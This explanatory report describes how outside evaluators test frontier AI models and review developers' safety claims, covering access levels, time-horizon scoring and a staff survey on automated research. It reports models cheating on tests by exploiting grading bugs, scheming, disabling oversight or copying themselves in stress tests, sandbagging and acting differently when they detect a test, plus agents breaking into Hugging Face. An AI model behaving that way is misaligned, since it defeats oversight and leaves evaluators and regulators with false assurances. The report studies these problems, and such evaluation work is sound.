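# How third-party AI evaluators test developers' safety claims and report to regulators

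## Who are the third-party AI evaluators?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside the AI companies that test advanced AI models or check the companies' safety claims. Several of the best known are nonprofits, and commercial firms and state bodies do similar work. The field is small, with a few dozen evaluators worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed legislation for independent checks on AI companies.

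A developer is a company that trains and releases advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model questions to answer or a situation to act in, then analyses its answers or actions. Some evaluations measure skills such as hacking, while others look for behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. An audit checks a company against stated criteria and ends in a formal conclusion for outside readers, much as a financial auditor signs off a company's accounts. People often say "audit" when they mean "evaluation", and the confusion has caused trouble in this field from the start.

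Some third-party evaluators are government institutes that test models. The two mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing a model does not amount to approving it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science is too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

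### Why a regulator needs outside evaluators

A regulator that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous usually starts without access to it. The developer keeps the model on its own machines, and before release nobody outside can use it without the developer's permission. The regulator can read the system card, which is the developer's own report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, but NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

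A developer might report that its model falls just short of the level at which it could help someone make a biological weapon. An official who sees only the score cannot tell how the test was run. The questions may have covered general microbiology, when the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work. The staff may have put little effort into elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and extra training to draw out a model's full ability, in which case a determined user would get more from it. Or the model's safeguards may have been on, so that it refused many of the questions and the score reflects the safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

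Developers' own testers work for companies that want to sell the model. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). The AI Security Institute says that outsiders can also choose which risks to examine, which matters because a developer could test honestly and still leave out an awkward subject. State testers can also draw on national security information when they design tests.

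The usual reply is that developers know their systems best. A White House official made this point to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a milder version of it, saying that outside work complements a developer's internal safety process but does not replace it. The claim about expertise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't answer Chowdhury's objection, which is about the developer's interest in the result.

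The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three uses for third-party evaluators. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. They can also supplement the developer's staff with more people or specialist knowledge. Confirmation and robustness are the most useful to a regulator. Supplementation mainly helps the developer do its own testing, so an outside evaluator's name in a system card does not by itself mean that anyone checked the developer's conclusions.

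### From a test to an official decision

Five steps connect an evaluator's work to a government's action: a test, a result, a claim about risk, a report and an official decision. In the biology case, the test might involve asking a model for help with virology problems. The result is the model's score compared with those of human experts. The claim about risk is that the model could, or could not, bring a novice materially closer to making a pathogen. The report presents this claim, and the official decision is how a government responds, which may mean taking no action.

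The developer decides whether an outsider gets the model, which version, for how long and with which safeguards removed. These terms vary, but the evaluator normally chooses the method. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that GPT-5 testers in biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without safety mitigations, and that several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, received four business days to examine OpenAI's later Astra model before release, although the two had agreed on five and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

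Evaluators may have no right to publish the results they produce. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, an unreleased model's outputs are OpenAI's confidential information, as is any work the assessor produces by using the model, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also pays assessors who accept payment, and says that no payment depends on what they find.

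Developers mostly make the claims about risk themselves. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, internal teams judge whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards leave an acceptable risk. Outsiders may contribute to either judgement. Getting from a score to a claim about risk also accounts for much of the difficulty, because a score means little until somebody has worked out how the ability would lead to harm, who would be harmed, and what obstacles stand in the way. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling and thinks that evaluation results cannot become assessments of risk without it.

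Sometimes the developer summarises an outside evaluator's findings in its system card, and sometimes the evaluator publishes its own account. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that studies how far models can act by themselves, first prepared a private report for each participating company. METR then wrote the public report, but it could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

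The official decision is the only stage that a government controls, and often it has no decision to make. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law made third-party evaluation mandatory. An evaluation therefore usually most directly informs the developer's own decision about whether and how to release the model. A regulator later in the chain has only the information that the earlier stages passed on.

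### The main organisations

The evaluators differ in what they can afford to examine and whom they answer to, and their legal form gives a first indication of both. METR's *Privacy Notice* describes it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a charity under US tax law, incorporated in Delaware. Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research are also nonprofits. Apollo Research began as a nonprofit, but in January 2026 it announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits while pursuing a stated public purpose. It specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works towards aims its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

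Faculty, unlike the others, belongs to a large consulting firm, Accenture. It leads Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, which means working inside the developer, and Anthropic pays for that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Among the government bodies, CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

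| Organisation | What it tests | Legal form | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How far models can act alone; risks from AI use inside developers | Nonprofit | Developers in private, then the public |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, deception, sabotage | Public benefit corporation, formerly a nonprofit | Developers and readers of system cards |
| Transluce | Deception and manipulation; the quality of developers' own tests | Nonprofit | Developers and the public |
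| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and skill | Nonprofit | Developers; the public through its disclosures |
| Irregular | Offensive cybersecurity | Outside lab, in OpenAI's description | Developers; the public after their review |
| Redwood Research | Risks of humans losing control of AI | Nonprofit | Researchers and the public |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Training and deployment, from inside Anthropic | Commercial firm | Anthropic |
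| UK AISI | Misuse, autonomy, effects on society, safeguards | State body | UK government and developers |
| US CAISI | New models, by voluntary agreement | State body | US government and developers |

The developer is among the readers in most rows, and it often sees the findings first. But some private evaluators also work directly with governments. METR partners with AISI, belongs to a consortium set up around the former US institute, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most general AI models. The rows also overlap. In early 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI, a company whose main business is supplying training data to developers, to evaluate models on its behalf. Participating developers could choose whether to share their results with the government, FedScoop reported.

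### From the 2023 pilots to the rush of 2026

METR is the oldest of these evaluators. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. That year she founded METR as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate organisation in December 2023 and had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it a few months later.

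In the first half of 2023, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. Many people took these tests for audits, but METR later clarified that they were not. It described them as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said they had provided no meaningful oversight. METR explained that it had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It added that nobody had formally committed to letting the findings influence a release, and that its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had already acknowledged the limited access in the GPT-4 system card. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones they tested.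 OpenAI wrote that testers would need to fine-tune the model and have the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risky abilities of the model it had launched.

In 2024, a blogger who followed the companies' safety practices complained that developers were hardly using outside evaluators at all. The blogger wrote that METR seemed to have had no access to unreleased models since those pilots, though many in the field believed it had standing access. The blogger could find only one recent case of a developer giving an evaluator early access, when Google DeepMind shared a model with AISI, and thought even that was minimal. The argument depended on distinguishing evaluation from red-teaming, in which invited experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour. The blogger roughly estimated that an evaluation suite might take specialists 10,000 hours to build.

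In a correction, the blogger partly qualified the complaint, noting that Google had paid outside groups to examine a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks in early 2024 and that they could turn its safety filters down or off. There were also practical obstacles. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant engineering support. A participant in that work blamed fairly ordinary disorder, as Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Someone else passed on a lab employee's opinion that outsiders were slow and got less out of a model than the lab's own staff did. This is hearsay, but if it's right, it weakens the case for relying on outsiders to find the limits of a model's ability, though not the case for having them check the developer's claims. A member of SecureBio wrote that the group would like to test models before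 release but that, without a government mandate, each lab decides whether to allow it.

Evaluators later gained more access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and that November the US and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. Those testers had early versions and the final candidates for launch, which closed one of the gaps OpenAI had admitted to with GPT-4.

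By the summer of 2026, evaluators were struggling to keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described problems with both the volume and the cost of testing. One evaluator said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that public release was no longer the barrier that mattered for harm. He and others wanted outsiders to test models during training, which would add to evaluators' work.

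Developers then lost control of their own systems in a series of incidents. In the best known, which METR and Redwood Research investigated, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With no legislation in prospect and White House officials favouring industry self-regulation, Curi described a race in September to decide who would count as a trusted evaluator. Some officials and executives thought the existing groups were too close to the developers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. At the end of that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

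In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first embedded assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Their assignments differ considerably in how much they serve people outside OpenAI. Transluce is to spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for the public as well as the company. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which never had access to the final version of GPT-4, is to run two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of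 training in which a model learns from rewards.

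## How do outside evaluators test a model?

An evaluator starts with a threat, which is a way a model could cause serious harm. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, the threat was that AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Nobody can test that directly, because it would happen over months inside a company. The evaluator has to give the model shorter tasks that require some of the same skills, then infer from the results whether the model poses the threat.

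### From a threat to a score

METR first turned the threat into two claims that a test could support or weaken. One was that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and the other was that AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR then tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun is real AI research, but its goal is set in advance, and in much research finding a good goal is the hard part. METR stated that it did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's own policies, and that it did not assess alignment, which is whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended.

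Evaluators like tasks that a computer can grade, because a program can mark a thousand attempts cheaply and by the same standard. But developers can train a model on anything a computer can grade. One of the main contributors to METR's best-known measure, writing for METR (2026), says this makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well a model would do in real work. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. One of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder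 to measure.

Once it has its tasks, the evaluator connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run code, use other tools and see the results before its next step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as repeatedly issuing commands in the wrong format. After this elicitation stage, they score the model on a separate, larger test set, because scores on the development tasks would partly reflect the staff's tuning.

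In METR's tests, the model attempts each task in the test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has limits on time and tokens, the chunks of text the model reads and writes. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repairs, so METR often has to restart. Staff then search the runs for cheating, with help from language models and keyword searches, and several people review whatever the search flags. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some evaluators get with an unreleased model.

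Six attempts at each task help because a model may fail once and pass the next time, but they don't make up for a shortage of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even sixty attempts at each task would therefore reveal little about other tasks of the same length.

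### Ability and tendency

That procedure measures ability, the most a model can do. Other evaluations measure tendency, what a model does when it has a choice. An evaluator measuring ability wants the model's best performance, but one measuring tendency has to avoid pushing the model towards the behaviour being tested.

To test OpenAI's o1 for scheming, Apollo Research built scenarios with conflicting goals and gave the model chances to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, according to its *A Science of Scheming*. It then checked whether o1 would deny what it had done. o1 sometimes schemed. In a wider study of six models in December 2024, several schemed when the testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Such a result is good evidence that a model can scheme, but weaker evidence that it would in ordinary use.

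A model can also be very able to do something but have little tendency to do it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on Apollo Research's tests of whether it could sabotage AI research, and did better than the human comparison group. A month later, Apollo found low rates of covert deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it described as comparable to the rates in GPT-5.3-Codex. An official who had seen only one of these results would have had a poor understanding of GPT-5.3-Codex.

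Evaluators often report the results of tendency tests as a comparison with other models. Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models, which were recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of Sol. Such a comparison helps a developer decide whether an update has made things worse, but it is less useful to a regulator because it would not reveal a flaw shared by the whole family of models.

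### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long humans take to do the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

To get the human times, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. (A few very slow attempts raise a geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average.) Where it has no reliable human times, it may use experts' estimates. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which one can write as:

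P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. The figure also does not carry over to other kinds of work. According to a METR author, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

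In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, its raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold. Sol sometimes cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

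| Rule for runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but it may understate ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. That result might interest someone worried about hacking, because breaking a test is also a skill, but it doesn't measure what the tasks were designed to measure. Discarding the runs would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to which task the model was attempting. In this case, it left METR without data for several of the long tasks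 that matter most for placing a strong model's curve.

The intervals come from bootstrapping. The evaluator draws many random samples from its own data, fits the curve again to each one, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers. If there are few long tasks, a handful of them can shift the curve a lot and make the range very wide. The upper end of the range for the second rule, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Bootstrapping measures only sampling uncertainty and doesn't account for the choice of scoring rule, which is why the interval for the first rule, 5 to 40 hours, doesn't contain the estimates from the other two.

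METR did not call any of these numbers a robust measurement. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, entirely because of a scoring decision. METR considers its tasks unreliable for anything above 16 hours. Two of the estimates are well above that limit, and the interval around the third extends past it. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so a slightly different test might have given different numbers under every scoring rule.

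The measure has worked better in easier conditions. When METR (2026) moved to its current set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. Sol was harder to measure because it cheated a lot and its ability was close to the limit of the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

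METR still had to assess the risk, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends less on METR's own measurement and more on OpenAI's numbers than a reader might assume.

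METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was easier. It considered the threats of automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model would copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor. That range is also wide, but the judgement didn't depend on the exact score because even the upper end was low enough to support it.

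### How access changes the result

An evaluator can run only the tests that the developer's access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on its own data. White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it runs, and the gradients, which show how changes to the model would alter its output. The paper then defines three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time the evaluator gets.

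| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chain of thought and versions without refusals | Minimal, such as the system prompt and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
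| AL3 | White-box, including activations and gradients | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Outside evaluators have often had less testing time than even the first level requires. METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, half the minimum. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They knew of no developer that had offered more than 20 days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. They believe developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. They based the levels on public documents, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how much more an evaluator finds at each level.

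An evaluator with limited access can miss a dangerous ability that the model has, which is called a false negative. If the safeguards stay on, the evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The evaluator may also have no time to build a suitable scaffold or to repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every hundred attempts on average, an evaluator who asks a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, the evaluator could estimate how likely the answer was without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning the model can also reveal abilities that safety training has hidden.

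The same lack of time and context can also cause false positives, in which the evaluator overestimates the danger. With Sol, for example, an evaluator who saw only which runs had passed would have counted the cheating as success and credited the model with weeks of skilled work. METR avoided this because it could read the runs and had the staff to review them. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access therefore also protects developers, because their models are less likely to get a worse reputation than they deserve.

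More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Similarly, an evaluator with only a few days will get little out of a thousand pages of internal documents.

### Models that recognise a test

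Up to this point, evaluators have been able to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. It most worries evaluators who measure a model's tendencies, because a deceptive model that detects a test has a reason to behave well.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, takes its best evidence from an experiment in which Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the share of runs in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results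 are better evidence that such thoughts affect behaviour than a correlation would be. The scenarios were artificial stress tests, though, so the percentages don't predict how often o3 deceives ordinary users.

Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only the evaluation awareness that the model writes down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the network's activations with probes, which are small detectors trained to pick out a particular concept, and with a second tool that turns activations into words. It found unverbalized evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time and verbalized awareness 0.8% of the time. Apollo Research also reports a figure of 16% from a different Anthropic technique. None of the three numbers should be treated as the true rate, because these methods are new and nobody has an independent record of when a model knows it is being tested.

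Models' awareness of being tested has already affected what evaluators will conclude. Apollo Research found both sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then in May 2026 recorded its highest rate of evaluation awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's own risk analysis for Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

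Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must now assume that a model is always aware it may be being tested, and that this awareness affects the result of any black-box test. This is a sensible working rule, but black-box tests still have value. o3 acted covertly in more than one run in eight even when its suspicion of being tested was left in place. A model that acts to appear safe has no obvious reason to fake bad behaviour, so a bad result is still informative. Awareness does weaken the evidence from good results, which are the ones a developer hopes to show a regulator.

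### The dispute over white-box access

As a remedy, Apollo Research proposes letting outside evaluators use the methods that developers already use to test their own models. At a minimum, evaluators would see the model's raw chain of thought and activations, and they would be able to fine-tune it and test versions with fewer safeguards. They would also get what Apollo calls steerable endpoints, connections that let them turn down the model's internal representation of being in a test while it works. When Anthropic turned down this representation in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. As a general rule, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

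Apollo has an interest in arguing for parity, since it carries out this kind of evaluation. The best examples of white-box testing in its argument are Anthropic's own, which suggests that developers can do the work without help. The case for parity still largely holds, because if black-box tests stop being reliable for detecting deception and only developers can look inside, outsiders will have to take a developer's word on whether its model is deceptive.

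Security is the most serious objection. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to make it more precise for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which consulted 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and research. The result is a matrix that rates how far each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would otherwise be much harder to carry out. This is part of the matrix, with a dash where the RUSI team gave no rating:

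| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues found that every type of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. They describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The rows are also broad. "Reading internals" covers both the activations and the weights, and its high rating for theft is based on the risk that someone copies the weights, which Apollo hasn't asked for. Steering falls under "changing internals", the most dangerous row, although it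 alters the model's activity during a run and doesn't change the stored weights. A developer that used the matrix to refuse Apollo's request would be applying ratings meant for much wider access.

Narrower access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help an outsider reverse-engineer a model and perhaps recover some of its weights. An evaluator could also misuse a version that never refuses, or unintentionally pass know-how from one developer to its competitors. Giving a model to trusted outsiders can also lead to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models,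 and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents suggest that people are willing to attack evaluators.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by working through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or by visiting the developer's offices. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, logs of every session, and secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an outsider can run an analysis but can't copy the model. Charnock and colleagues think measures like these, many of them routine in other industries, would probably be enough. They concede that some of the privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

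The other objection is the burden on the developer, which security measures increase. Its engineers have to build the interface, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A longer evaluation can delay the release. It can also go out of date, because the model may change a good deal in 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single point of contact at the developer and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every time. They also propose varying the level of access, with AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for a large jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. That seems a better way to limit the burden than a uniform rule, though it doesn't settle who decides how large the jump is.

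Even white-box access to a finished model has limits. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection rather than to behave better. Finding out would require examining the developer's internal systems during training. METR considers this impossible in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, which is one reason evaluators have sought positions inside the developers.

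## How do they check a developer's own account of its safety?

A developer can run good tests and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, so evaluators also review the developer's claims. The reviewer examines each step of the developer's argument, asks for the evidence behind it, and may never run the model. These reviews usually cover a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose.

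METR asks three questions about each major claim in a risk report. First, has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or has it left doubts that a little more information would settle? Second, does the reasoning support the claim, with no more confidence than the evidence allows? Third, does METR itself agree with the claim? To answer the third question, METR may use evidence from any source. It can therefore agree with a claim and still think the developer argued for it badly, as it did in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

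### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section on AI that could do most of the research and development (R&D) in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and that a model with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm if it were doing this work. It concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe in these ways was very low.

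Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best. It compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher at the company, a grade it calls L4. It argued that a model that can't do an L4's job can't replace the whole research staff, and considered this enough to call the risk low for now.

Anthropic's automated tests gave little support to the comparison with an L4. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. On a second suite it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for scores below 0.6. The higher score doesn't prove that the model can do the job, but it means the test can't rule that out. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and found the pace roughly steady, but said it had low confidence in that finding. It therefore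 relied mostly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

### What sixteen answers can rule out

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an L4. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold. Participants said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

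At first, five of the 16 participants chose something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them ended up below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a negative answer and told METR that the person had clearly been answering something different. METR replied that an accurate summary would mention one participant who didn't answer and 15 who, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

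METR rated the sample size a minor issue. Its review doesn't calculate what 16 people can establish, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a share p of similar staff would put the chance at 50% or more. In a random sample of n people, the probability that none of them would say so is:

(1 − p)^n

If one colleague in ten disagreed (p = 10%), the probability that all 15 answers agree would be about 21%, so a unanimous result would not be surprising. The probability falls to 5% only when p reaches about 18%. The same calculation gives an upper limit on p for each way of counting the survey answers.

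| Way of counting | Answers above the lowest option | Share of similar staff who might disagree (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counts as a no | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Missing answer left out | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Missing answer counts as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These limits overstate how much the survey shows, because they are calculated as if the 16 people were a random sample. Anthropic chose them deliberately, to mix people from general research channels with people in infrastructure and maintenance roles.

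The follow-up affects the result much more than the missing answer does. METR called the follow-up a minor issue too. It thought employees might feel pressed to give reassuring answers in a conversation, but it had no reason to expect strong pressure in this case. However, it saw only summaries of what people said. METR's view seems a little lenient, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

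METR's more serious complaint was that the lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50%. Someone who saw a 1% chance of the model replacing an L4 within three months would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 45% chance. Surveying more people wouldn't fix this, since the range would be just as wide if 1,600 employees ticked that box. The survey can therefore support the claim that most staff like those surveyed thought replacement unlikely, but not that they thought it very unlikely, which is closer to what Anthropic needed.

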